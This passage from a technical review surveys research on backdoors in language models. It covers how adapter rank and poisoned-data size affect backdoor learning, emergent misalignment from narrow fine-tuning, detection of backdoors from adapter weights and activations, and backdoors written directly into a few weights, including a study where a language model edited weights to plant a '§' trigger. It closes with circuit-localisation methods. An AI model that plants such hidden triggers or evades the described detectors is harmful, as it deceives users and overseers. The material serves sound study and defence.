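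The rank-16 runs also suggest that training signal limits success. A rank-16 adapter trained on 19 poisoned examples works about as often as a rank-8 adapter trained on 25. The rank-16 adapter can represent the backdoor, because it learns the behaviour fully from a few more examples of the same rule. Too little training signal must therefore be why it works only half the time with 19 examples, and may well be why the rank-8 adapter does so with 25.

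Lelle also trained for only 200 steps of 16 examples each. This is between five and six passes through the data, so the model trained on poisoned examples only about 140 times. The comparison also does not isolate rank perfectly, because Lelle kept α at 16, which gave each rank a different multiplier.

A larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, needed fewer poisoned examples. Its rank-16 adapters averaged 85 percent with 10 examples and 96 percent with 15. Its matrices are more than twice as wide as those in the 1.5B model, so rank 16 is a smaller fraction of their full rank. The adapter's rank relative to the size of the matrix is evidently not what matters.

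Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did vary the length of training in *LoRA Users Beware*, in a related experiment on shortcuts. They inserted dates into half of the film reviews in one class, making each of those reviews 10 percent longer, and fine-tuned small classifiers on the full set. They then measured how much accuracy rose when the test reviews had dates too. The table gives the rise in percentage points for a 22-million-parameter model.

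| Training steps | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| 5,000 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 30,000 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |

The gap between rank 1 and rank 64 falls from 13 points after 500 steps to less than one after 30,000, so most of the apparent effect of rank came from stopping early. But the smaller adapters in this table depended more on the planted feature, the opposite of Lelle's result, so the table shows only that short runs can exaggerate differences between ranks. Lelle has not trained the rank-8 adapter for longer, or on more poisoned examples, to see whether it reaches 100 percent, which would be needed to settle the question for backdoors.

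### Whether low rank protects a model

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning does, and advises using the lowest rank that is enough for the task. *LoRA Users Beware* warns in its abstract that adapters that use fewer resources are more vulnerable to aggressive attacks. The two papers mostly address different situations, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

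Liang and colleagues base their argument on the neural tangent kernel. For a network f and two inputs x and x′, it is the product of two gradients with respect to the weights:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

The kernel for two inputs measures how much a small training step on one changes the output for the other. Let z and z′ be the vectors that reach a given layer for these inputs. In full fine-tuning, the layer's own contribution to the kernel depends on z·z′. With LoRA, it depends on (Az)·(Az′), because the adapter receives its input only through the matrix A. If A has r rows and z has n entries, A discards n − r directions of z. With rank 8 and 1,536 entries, it discards 1,528 directions. The usual starting values of A also reduce the remaining directions' contribution to the kernel to about a third of its size.

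A model can learn a backdoor without getting worse at its ordinary work only if the training steps for triggered and clean inputs interfere very little with each other. Liang and colleagues reason that fewer possible triggers meet this condition when an adapter has fewer usable directions. They prove that LoRA's kernel is smaller under their assumptions, but they connect this result to backdoors only by an informal argument.

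The theory assumes an infinitely wide network, a strong assumption that keeps the kernel constant throughout training, so A in effect stays at its random starting values. In practice, training changes A and can turn one of its reading directions towards the trigger. In one of their experiments, changing the spread of A's starting values had little effect on robustness to random label errors, contrary to the theory, and they suggest this is because the weights moved. They also note that their theory concerns how the model can change during training, not what the finished adapter can express. A low-rank adapter may therefore be slow to learn a backdoor but still able to express it.

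The main experiments used BERT-large, an older language model, fine-tuned on tasks with two possible answers. Between 0.1 and 0.45 percent of the training examples contained a trigger. On triggered test inputs, the LoRA models kept up to 30 percent higher accuracy than fully fine-tuned ones on some tasks, and did about equally well on another. Accuracy under attack also fell as the rank increased from 4 to 512. Each run was repeated five times, but the learning rate was ten times higher for low-rank adapters than for high-rank ones and full fine-tuning, so rank was not the only difference. Low rank was a disadvantage when the attack flipped random labels without using a trigger.

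Mateos Salles and colleagues trained classifiers with 22 million to 24 billion parameters, mostly at ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64. They inserted tokens only into examples of one class and left the labels correct. The token is therefore a shortcut that helps with the training task, unlike a backdoor, which works against that task. One rank-64 model assigned 24,686 of 25,000 film reviews to class 0 when every review contained a single token that had accompanied that class in training. Another, trained with a token for class 1, assigned 24,488 to class 1. Even at rank 1, predictions came to depend on the token as the share of training examples containing it grew.

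When each example contained only one inserted token, higher-rank adapters relied on that token more, which agrees with Liang and colleagues' experiments and with Lelle's. Low rank did worse only under heavy injection, when the inserted tokens added 10 percent to the length of half the examples in a class, and even then not consistently. For Llama 3 8B on film reviews, accuracy rose by almost the same amount at rank 1 (0.95 points) and rank 64 (0.85 points). For a three-billion-parameter OpenELM model on common-sense questions, it rose more at rank 64 than at rank 1.

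The way reliance was measured probably contributes to the heavy-injection result. A token that gives away the answer helps a classifier more if it has learned the real task badly, and after 500 steps a rank-1 adapter may well have learned less of the task than a rank-64 one. The comparison did not include full fine-tuning, so it can't refute the claim that LoRA is more robust than full fine-tuning.

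The evidence suggests that low adapter rank weakens a backdoor with a rare trigger, at least in short training runs. If low rank only slows learning, it offers little protection, because whoever controls the training can continue it until the backdoor works.

### Broad misalignment and gated behaviour

Emergent misalignment is a broad change in a model's behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after models they had trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The misaligned behaviour needs no trigger. A broad shift like this is easier for an adapter to learn than a backdoor, though researchers often cite emergent misalignment as evidence of how small a harmful change can be.

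A rank-1 adapter can produce a broad shift by reading something that all inputs share. The reading a·x is then nearly constant, so the adapter adds almost the same vector every time. Vectors that researchers add by hand in this way are called steering vectors. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reports results that fit this explanation. It reproduced the effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model by training an adapter on a single layer, and then extracted steering vectors from the trained adapters. A backdoor needs a·x to stay near zero until the trigger appears.

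Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, compared a single rank-1 adapter with rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-14B. They trained both on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also tried the reverse order. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model score them. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

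Both set-ups produced misaligned models, so one rank-1 adapter was enough. The experiment doesn't show how much rank matters, because the set-ups also differed in several other ways. The rank-1 adapter had α = 256 and therefore a multiplier of 256, while the rank-32 adapters had α = 64 and a multiplier of 2. A large multiplier lets small trained weights cause a large change. The rank-1 set-up also used twice the learning rate and adapted a different number of matrices.

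The broad shift also depended on superficial features of the data. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove it, and another round of risky advice did not bring it back. Rao and colleagues then noticed the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Earlier work had linked the start of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's direction. Rao and colleagues did see one turn, around step 200, but the amount of misalignment did not change with it.

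*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, is the most detailed test of rank. Cundy trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Larger adapters learned the narrow task better, as loss on held-out insecure code fell steadily with rank, but broad misalignment peaked at about rank 50. Cundy's explanation is that a very small adapter learns too little to change much, while a very large one can learn the specific skill. For adapters of intermediate size, the easiest way to produce insecure code may be to strengthen a malicious persona that the base model already has.

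This would mean that a narrow bad behaviour needs more rank than a broad one, but the evidence is weak. Only about 2 percent of answers were misaligned, and two of the questions accounted for most of the effect. Above rank 192, Cundy stored the model in a less precise number format to fit it into memory. The better-trained models answered in code more often, and the judge tended to mark those answers as incoherent, which excluded them from the count. This could explain some of the decline in misalignment at high ranks. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks, which the persona explanation alone does not predict.

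A broad shift can also become conditional without any increase in rank. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained rank-32 adapters for three models on harmful medical advice, with no harmless examples. Every training prompt asked for an answer between start and end tags. With the same instruction in the test prompts, 12.2 to 22.8 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.0 to 1.0 percent without it. Adding harmless examples made little difference. The condition may arise because training turns the adapters' reading directions towards whatever the training inputs share, which here includes the tag instruction.

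The instruction controlled misalignment less reliably for financial advice, where 6 to 16 percent of answers were misaligned without it and 21 to 40 percent with it. Saxena tested only rank-32 adapters, so the results do not establish that a rank-1 adapter could confine misalignment to prompts containing the instruction. They do show that a model can learn a condition for bad behaviour without training on examples of good behaviour where the trigger is absent.

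### Traces that low-rank backdoors leave

A low-rank backdoor can still be detectable from the adapter's weights. Lelle measured the norm of the update to each weight matrix in 30 backdoored rank-16 adapters and four clean ones. The norms varied more from matrix to matrix in every backdoored adapter than in any clean one. The same statistic separated three backdoored adapters from three clean ones at rank 8, where the backdoor worked only half the time, and at rank 32. Measures of whether a few directions dominate each update did worse, so the backdoor did not show up as one unusually strong direction.

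The trace was small, with updates to the MLP matrices only 2 to 3 percent larger on average in the backdoored adapters. It may also come from fitting a few contradictory labels in the poisoned data instead of from the backdoor. Lelle trained one adapter each on 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, too few for a working backdoor, and their norms also varied more than those of any clean adapter. In the 7B model, the statistic was little better than chance, because changing the seed altered the norms more than the poisoned examples did.

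Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, looked at what the adapter reads while the model processes a prompt. For each adapted matrix they measured the size of Ax at every token. If M is the largest value in the prompt and m the average, their score is

s = M log(1 + M/m)

A prompt's score on a matrix is high when a few tokens produce an unusually large reading. The method first runs 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5 percent of matrices whose scores vary least. It then rejects any prompt whose average score on those matrices is far above normal.

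The detector was tested on 75 backdoored adapters for five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The backdoors included imitations of the sleeper agents and triggers with several parts. The detector rejected 98.5 percent of triggered prompts and let 96.6 percent of clean ones through. It caught 81 percent when it monitored every matrix and 55 percent when it monitored a random 5 percent of them. That 5 percent is a detector setting, not an estimate of how much of the adapter the backdoor occupies. The spikes are consistent with the adapters' reading directions responding to the trigger, but all 75 adapters had backdoors, and an unusual token might cause similar spikes in a harmless one.

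Some backdoors change a model's internal state even without their trigger. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, studied rank-32 adapters for school mathematics with a hidden trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. They computed the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, on prompts without the trigger, all five backdoored adapters turned this direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did. This shift probably comes from the training to comply with harmful requests, so a backdoor unrelated to refusal might not cause it.

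Huo and colleagues then tried to undo the damage by adding a correction, mainly along the base model's refusal direction, in the last eight layers. Average attack success fell from 77 to 39 percent in Llama 3 8B, from 74 to 40 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 78 to 50 percent in Mistral 7B, while maths accuracy fell by one to two points. The correction makes the model more likely to refuse in general, so some of the drop in attack success may come from that rather than from undoing the backdoor.

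## Backdoors written directly into a few weights

Weight editing means calculating a change to some of a model's weights and writing it directly into the model, without training. Like a working adapter, a working edit gives an upper bound on the number of parameters the backdoor needs, and there is no training length or learning rate to confuse the result. But two edits that produce the same backdoor equally well can differ by a factor of several thousand in the number of weights they change.

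### An MLP matrix as a memory

The usual target is the down matrix of an MLP, which turns the layer's neuron values into a vector for the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat this matrix as a linear associative memory, an idea from 1972. The matrix stores pairs of vectors, called keys and values. When a key comes in, roughly the matching value comes out. Adding an outer product changes the value for one key:

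W′ = W + uvᵀ

The arithmetic is the same as for a rank-1 adapter: the edit measures the input along the direction v and adds a proportional amount of u to the output. Meng and colleagues used such updates to rewrite single facts in GPT-2 XL, such as changing the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. The edited model gave the new answer in 99.8 percent of 10,000 test cases.

Like the adapter, the edit has no threshold, so an unrelated input that overlaps slightly with v is also shifted slightly. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) argues that every such edit slightly disturbs the model's internal vectors for all inputs, and that the damage may build up over many edits.

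A single neuron can avoid most of this leakage. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe each neuron as a key-value pair, with the input weights as the key and the output weights as the value. The nonlinear function between them keeps the neuron's activation near zero until the input matches the key well enough. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, collected the texts that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as texts about television shows or texts that end with the word "substitutes".

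So one rewritten neuron can hold one conditional response, but this does not mean that a model stores the behaviours it learns in training one per neuron. In the model Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and the layer's top prediction differed from every individual neuron's at least 68 percent of the time.

### From BadEdit to automatic editing

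*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the key-value idea to backdoors. It edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J using only 15 example inputs and reached attack success rates of up to 100 percent. By the paper's count, the edits changed 31 million of 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 XL and 200 million of 6 billion in GPT-J, or about 2 and 3 percent. These figures are the full sizes of the three MLP matrices edited in each model, one per layer. The updates to those matrices have low rank, because each key-value pair adds at most one to the rank. With 15 triggered and 15 clean examples, the rank of each update can't exceed 30, out of a possible 1,600 in GPT-2 XL or 4,096 in GPT-J.

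In BadEdit, people chose the layers and the update formula. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) left both choices to a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It had the target model's weights, a plain description of the rule, a few hundred labelled reviews and a limited number of test runs, but it could not use gradient training and had no hint about where to edit. The targets were Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM3-3B. For each target, Liu and colleagues ran three sessions on IMDb film reviews and three on Yelp business reviews. The 18 sessions cost an average of $1.74 each.

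The task was to label a review as Positive or Negative. The prompt ended with the review and the word "Sentiment:", and the model's answer was whichever of the two labels it gave the higher probability. A lone section sign (§) after "Sentiment:" was the trigger and had to turn Positive into Negative. Liu and colleagues tested every review in six versions:

| Version | Position of the symbol | Required answer |
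|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | true label |
| In the review | § inside the review text | true label |
| Doubled | §§ after "Sentiment:" | true label |
| With full stop | §. after "Sentiment:" | true label |
| Spaced pair | § § after "Sentiment:" | true label |
| Exact trigger | § alone after "Sentiment:" | Negative |

A backdoor that merely reacted to the symbol would fail four of the six tests. Many backdoor experiments report results only for clean inputs and exact triggers, so they would miss this kind of failure.

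After each session, Liu and colleagues loaded the saved weights without the editing model present and tested them on more than 4,000 new reviews from each source. Attack success averaged 99.2 percent on reviews from the source used for editing and 97.6 percent on reviews from the other source. Before editing, the models had mislabelled 0.7 to 5.1 percent of positive reviews that carried the trigger. Accuracy on clean reviews rose by 0.3 percentage points on average. For each edited model, they also recorded the largest increase in errors on any of the four near-trigger versions, taking positive and negative reviews separately. This increase averaged 3.7 points on reviews from the source used for editing and 6.5 on reviews from the other source. It was largest, at 8.75 to 10.5 points, when edits fitted to Yelp reviews, which are shorter and more uniform, were tested on IMDb reviews.

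Making the models respond to the trigger was easier than avoiding errors on near-triggers. The first edits flipped 67 to 90 percent of positive reviews, depending on the model, but also raised errors on near-triggers by 25 to 55 points. The editing model needed several revisions to fix this, averaging 3.8 candidate edits per session. Most of the improvement came from choosing a better direction, which does not necessarily require changing more weights.

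In 17 of the 18 sessions, the final edit was in the last layer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the trigger becoming easier to distinguish from near-triggers as the model processes it. In one Llama run, the first layer separated the exact trigger from the near-triggers by a factor of 1.5 to 5, and the last layer by a factor of 60. The one exception, an edit to the middle of Qwen, needed a relative change of 7.6 percent, compared with 0.9 to 2.7 percent in the other Qwen runs. It also caused the largest loss in mathematics, though a single run can't show that the choice of layer was the cause.

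Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In GPT-2 XL, edits to layers 15 to 35 reached nearly 100 percent attack success, while edits to the last five layers did much worse. The position of the trigger probably explains the difference. BadEdit inserted its trigger word at a random place in the text and edited the response at that word, so later attention layers had to carry the effect to the answer. In Liu and colleagues' prompts, the trigger comes immediately before the answer, so the effect doesn't have to move to another position.

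The edits had small effects on other abilities. The table gives the mean change across six edited versions of each model. Changes are in percentage points, except for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Test | Qwen | Llama | SmolLM3 | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven multiple-choice benchmarks | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | +0.16% | +0.70% | +0.43% | +0.43% |
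| Instruction following | −0.80 | +0.03 | −0.55 | −0.44 |
| School mathematics, any answer format | −2.54 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.91 |
| School mathematics, required format | −2.57 | −0.10 | −2.41 | −1.69 |

The mid-layer edit lowered the mathematics score by 6.25 points, or 32 of 512 problems. Without it, Qwen's average loss would be about 1.8 points. SmolLM3 could still do the mathematics, but more often left out the marker that the strict scoring requires before the final answer.

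Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. The Llama edits lowered accuracy on clean reviews of the unfamiliar kind by only 0.09 points, but they flipped about 46 predictions in each test set of about 4,000, some to Positive and some to Negative.

### One neuron against 22 million entries

Two of the 18 edits show how much a backdoor's size depends on how it is measured. In Llama-3.2-1B, the editing model rewrote one neuron in the last layer. The neuron's gate, up and down weights total 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 numbers, and no other weight in the model changed. In SmolLM3-3B, the editing model added a single outer product to the last layer's down matrix, which changed 22.47 million of the matrix's 22.54 million entries.

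| Measure | Neuron edit (Llama) | Matrix edit (SmolLM3) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on IMDb and Yelp | 99.8% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Entries changed | 6,144 | 22.47 million |
| Share of the model | 0.0005% | about 0.7% |
| Rank | 1 in each of three matrices | 1 in one matrix |
| Numbers that define the edit | 6,144 | 13,056 |
| Relative norm | perhaps 1.6% in each matrix | 0.54% in one matrix |

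The matrix edit changes about 3,700 times as many entries as the neuron edit. Its rank is no higher, though, and its total rank across all matrices is lower, at one instead of three. Its u has 2,048 entries and its v has 11,008, so 13,056 numbers define the whole update, only about twice as many as the neuron edit uses.

The order may even reverse when the edits are compared by norm. The 1.6 percent figure for the neuron edit is an estimate. A layer in this Llama model has 8,192 neurons, so a typical neuron's weights in each matrix have a norm of about 1/√8,192, or 1.1 percent, of the matrix's norm. Replacing them with unrelated weights of the same size changes the matrix by √2 times that, or 1.6 percent. The norm of the change would rise or fall with the size of the new weights.

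The count of 22.47 million also depends on how precisely the weights are stored. The typical change is about half a percent of the typical weight, close to the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers. Rounding to bf16 would therefore probably erase many of the changes and make the same edit look sparser.

The two edits differ mainly in where they put the detector for the trigger. The neuron edit builds a new detector from the gate and up weights and attaches a response to it. The matrix edit leaves all existing neurons alone and reads the trigger from the pattern of their 11,008 values, so v has to be spread over all of them. The neuron edit's change to the down weights is also an outer product, but its v is zero except at one neuron. The number of changed entries therefore depends less on how complicated the backdoor is than on whether its detector is in one neuron or spread across existing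 ones.

These two edits are in different models, but *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) reports much the same contrast within one model. Four frontier models edited Qwen2.5-0.5B to perform harmless tasks such as giving antonyms or adding seven. Claude Fable 5.1's finished edits changed a median of 8,512 entries and reached an average accuracy of 88.5 percent. A rank-one update trained in the ordinary way reached 88.2 percent. It changed about 4.36 million entries, roughly 500 times as many, but only about 5,800 numbers define it, which makes it the smaller of the two by that count.

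The number of changed entries did help predict side effects. None of the 44 edits with fewer than 100,000 changed entries raised perplexity by more than 5 percent, compared with 4 of the 41 edits between 100,000 and 10 million and 5 of the 14 above that. Small edits could still do harm. Gemini 4's edits lowered accuracy on other tasks by an average of 13 points when the prompt gave worked examples, and two of the edits that interfered had only 4,478 changed entries.

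### The smallest change that can alter an output

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, ask how far weights must move, as measured by the norm, before a network gives a different answer. Their exact result covers changes to a single matrix. Let z be the vector that reaches the matrix, and δ the change in the matrix's output that would make the rest of the network give the new answer. The smallest update that produces δ is

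ΔW = δzᵀ/‖z‖², with norm ‖δ‖/‖z‖.

This is an outer product again, so the smallest edit for a single input always has rank one. For several inputs, let Z hold the incoming vectors as columns and D the required changes. The smallest update is then DZ⁺, where Z⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Z, which generalises the inverse to matrices that may not have one. The update's rank is at most the number of inputs whose outputs change, and also at most the rank of D, which matters more here. If every triggered input needs a push in the same direction, a rank-one update is enough, however many such inputs there are. Liu and colleagues' task fits this case because every triggered review needs a push from Positive towards Negative. In 17 of 18 sessions, the editing model aimed its update along that direction.

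The formula also shows how much larger an edit must be to act on z without affecting a near-trigger. If the near-trigger's vector makes an angle φ with z, the smallest possible norm is ‖δ‖/(‖z‖ sin φ). At 90 degrees the edit doesn't need to be any larger, but at 10 degrees it has to be 5.8 times larger, and at 1 degree 57 times larger. If the two vectors are identical, no change to that matrix can separate them. A small angle may be why the mid-layer edit to Qwen had to be so large.

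Evans and Tanner's more general result is a lower bound for changes to any number of layers at once:

‖Δθ‖ ≥ γ/(√2 L)

Here Δθ is the change to all the weights together, and γ is the margin by which the model's top answer led the runner-up before the edit. L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the output scores can move per unit of change in the weights. The required change is larger when the model is more confident in its answer and smaller when its scores are more sensitive to the weights.

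If only the last matrix changes, L is the length of its input vector. With a lead of 4 points and an input of length 50, the change must have a norm of at least 4/(1.414 × 50), or 0.057. If the matrix's norm is 100, that minimum is less than 0.06 percent of it. The exact formula gives the same number here, so the bound can't be improved. For changes deeper in the network, the bound is usually less precise.

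Evans and Tanner checked the exact formula on a small five-layer network by training one layer at a time to change a single answer, with a penalty on the size of the weight change. The answer never changed when the norm of the weight change was below the predicted minimum. With a moderate penalty, training flipped the answer in the fourth and fifth layers with weight changes 6 or 7 percent above the minimum. The first layer needed a weight change with about four times the norm of the one in the fourth.

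The exact formula requires the part of the network after the edited matrix to be locally invertible, so that one can work backwards from the desired output to the required δ. Language models don't satisfy this, so for Phi-2, Evans and Tanner replace that part with a linear approximation and describe the result as a sensitivity analysis, not a guarantee. The lower bound doesn't require invertibility, but L is hard to compute in a large network. They estimate L from the network's sensitivity at its current weights, although a strict guarantee would need a limit that holds everywhere between the old weights and the new ones.

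The theory is also of limited use for ruling out a backdoor. The bound depends on the margin on triggered inputs, which an inspector can't measure without knowing the trigger. And the results cover only the norm of the update, not how many entries it changes. The update with the smallest norm normally changes nearly every entry of its matrix, and the edit with the fewest changed entries may need a much larger norm.

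Nor does a bound on the norm say how often an edit will act by accident. Sutton and colleagues prove a separate result about this for a neuron that they tune to a single prompt. The probability that a randomly drawn prompt sets it off is at most

2^(−(1 + n)/2)

where n is the intrinsic dimension of the model's internal vectors for such prompts, a measure of how widely they spread. If n is 20, the probability is at most about 1 in 1,450, and if n is 40, about 1 in 1.5 million. In their experiments n was highest about halfway through the model, and edits worked best there. The bound is strong for varied, unrelated prompts. It is probably weak for a group of near-triggers such as "§§", whose internal vectors lie close together, and those were the inputs that gave Liu and colleagues' editing model the most trouble.

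### How far the results reach

Liu and colleagues tested about the simplest possible backdoor. Negative reviews keep their label, so the model only has to answer "Negative" whenever the symbol is present, regardless of the review's content. A backdoor that writes exploitable code has to produce hundreds of different tokens that fit the program. A rank-one change in the last layer can't do this alone, because it can only push the output along one fixed direction. A rank-one change in an earlier layer might, if it activated the model's existing ability to write bad code, but Liu and colleagues didn't test anything like that.

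The trigger was also simple, a single rare symbol that always appeared in the same place in the same prompt template. Skianis and Likas's results suggest that the template matters a great deal. The accuracy of Claude Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13 percent when the prompt phrased the same task as a question and answer. When Skianis and Likas told another editing model, GPT-6 Astra, that they would score its edits on four wordings, average accuracy across the four rose from 32 to 78 percent. But the median number of changed weights grew 16-fold, from about 546,000 to 8.7 million, and these edits reached only 21 percent accuracy on five other wordings.

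An edited neuron may also respond to something broader than its designer intended. In 23 of Skianis and Likas's working edits, the main new neuron had a median activation of 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other tasks and zero on ordinary text, so it mostly detected the prompt format rather than the task. They also found five edits in which a rewritten neuron was plainly visible in the weights but other changes produced most of the accuracy.

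Harder tasks led to far larger edits. In Qwen2.5-7B, Gemini 4 changed 29,000 weights to make the model label the sentiment of film reviews, the smallest of seven edits. To make the model count the letters in a word, Gemini 4 changed 7.06 billion weights, nearly the whole model. The sentiment edit is therefore a poor guide to what other behaviours might need. The letter-counting edit is also a poor estimate of what that task needs, because a trained rank-one update to a single matrix, defined by about 22,500 numbers, reached 85 percent accuracy on it, compared with 100 percent for the larger edit.

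## Locating a backdoor inside a trained network

When a backdoor is trained into a model rather than edited in by hand, there is no record of which weights hold it. An adapter on every matrix changes almost all of a model's weights, and many of those changes may have nothing to do with the trigger. To find the ones that do, researchers switch off or overwrite some of the model's components while it runs and check whether the backdoor still works. Their answers range from less than 0.1 percent of a model's neurons to 97 percent of an adapter, and a good part of that range comes from differences in their methods.

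### Ablation, patching and learned masks

In an ablation, the researcher runs the model on a triggered prompt but replaces the output of a chosen component, so the later layers compute with the replacement. If this lowers the attack success rate across many prompts, the component contributed to the backdoor. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resampling uses its output on another prompt.

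The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the original values. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, had a small Qwen model pick a country's capital from two options, and selected 12 neurons with a large effect. Zeroing them cut the right answer's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also did almost nothing. Their values barely change between questions, so zeroing had removed a constant that the model relies on, not information about the capital. A component that zero ablation identifies in a backdoored model may likewise supply something the model needs for any answer.

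Activation patching uses two prompts that differ only in the trigger. The researcher records one component's internal values while the model runs on one prompt, then copies them into the run on the other. Copying from the untriggered run into the triggered one, known as noising, shows whether the backdoor needs the trigger's effect on that component. Copying the other way, known as denoising, shows whether that effect is enough to start the behaviour.

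Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, used a form of denoising to rank attention heads. They averaged each head's output over triggered prompts, wrote that average into the head on a clean prompt x, and measured how much more likely the backdoored answer y′ became:

effect = P(y′ | x, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into an average per token, so a ten-token answer with a probability of 0.001 scores about 0.5. Without the exponent, long answers would always score close to zero.

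Patching thousands of neurons one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate each component's effect first, by multiplying the change in its value by the gradient of the output with respect to that value. These estimates, called attributions, can be badly wrong. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's vector as a sum of a few learned features, to examine a backdoor that switches a model's output to French. Three features in a late layer ranked in the top 20 by attribution on 68 to 92 percent of prompts, but ablating all three raised the share of French answers from 71 to 77 percent.

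Researchers can search all components at once by learning a mask. Each component has a switch, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. Gradient descent adjusts the switches while the weights stay fixed, using a loss that rewards the desired behaviour and penalises the number of components used. The researchers then round each switch to 0 or 1 and test the resulting circuit.

### Why the two tests give different sizes

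Researchers call a circuit necessary if removing it stops the backdoor, and sufficient if keeping only that circuit preserves the backdoor. Suppose a model has two copies of the same backdoor mechanism. Each copy is a chain of three parts, one that detects the trigger, one that carries the signal to where the answer begins, and one that writes the response. Either chain alone is enough to produce the behaviour, so each is sufficient without being necessary.

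| Requirement | Smallest set that meets it | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the set stops the backdoor | one part from each chain | 2 |
| The set produces the backdoor alone | one whole chain | 3 |
| Both of the above | one whole chain and one part of the other | 4 |
| The set includes every part involved | both chains | 6 |

Removing any single part has no effect, so a search that ablates components one at a time would find nothing. With n chains of L parts each, the four sizes are n, L, L + n − 1 and nL. Disabling a single chain of ten parts takes one removal, even though the behaviour depends on all ten. Ten single-part backups must all be removed, because any one of them can produce the behaviour alone.

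Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use logic gates to explain why circuit searches can miss backups. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs. They prove that noising recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, that denoising recovers complete OR gates but not complete AND gates, and that both recover ADDER gates. Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to miss backups. The smallest sufficient circuit contains every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate, while the reverse is true of the smallest circuit whose removal has the full effect.

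Trained models do have backups of this kind. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three models two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying in the values of 12 selected neurons from the matching one-step question, which asks only for the country, made the model prefer the one-step answer (“France” over “Paris” in this example) in 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each combination. The smallest subset that changed the model's preference had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 successful combinations, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference.

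Backups were more common when the model was unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was confident (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data. A well-trained backdoor usually gives confident answers, so it might have fewer backups. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that circuits for the same task can have no parts in common.

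### Early searches among modules and attention heads

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, made an early attempt to locate a backdoor. They trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) and three-layer toy models (338,000 parameters) to produce toxic text after a trigger. In the toy models, mean-ablating any single MLP removed the behaviour completely, while ablating the second layer's attention strengthened it. They could also restore the backdoor to its original strength by replacing an MLP with a matrix of rank one or two, although replacing the first layer's MLP made the model worse at predicting text.

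The results for GPT-2 Medium were less clear. Its backdoor was weak, with a success rate of 0.29 as measured by a toxicity classifier. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered this to between 0.13 and 0.19, and ablating those in layers 2 and 3 together lowered it to 0.12. Ablating the MLP in layer 5, or anything after layer 8, made no difference. Ablating the first layer's MLP brought the rate to zero, but the model also stopped writing coherent text.

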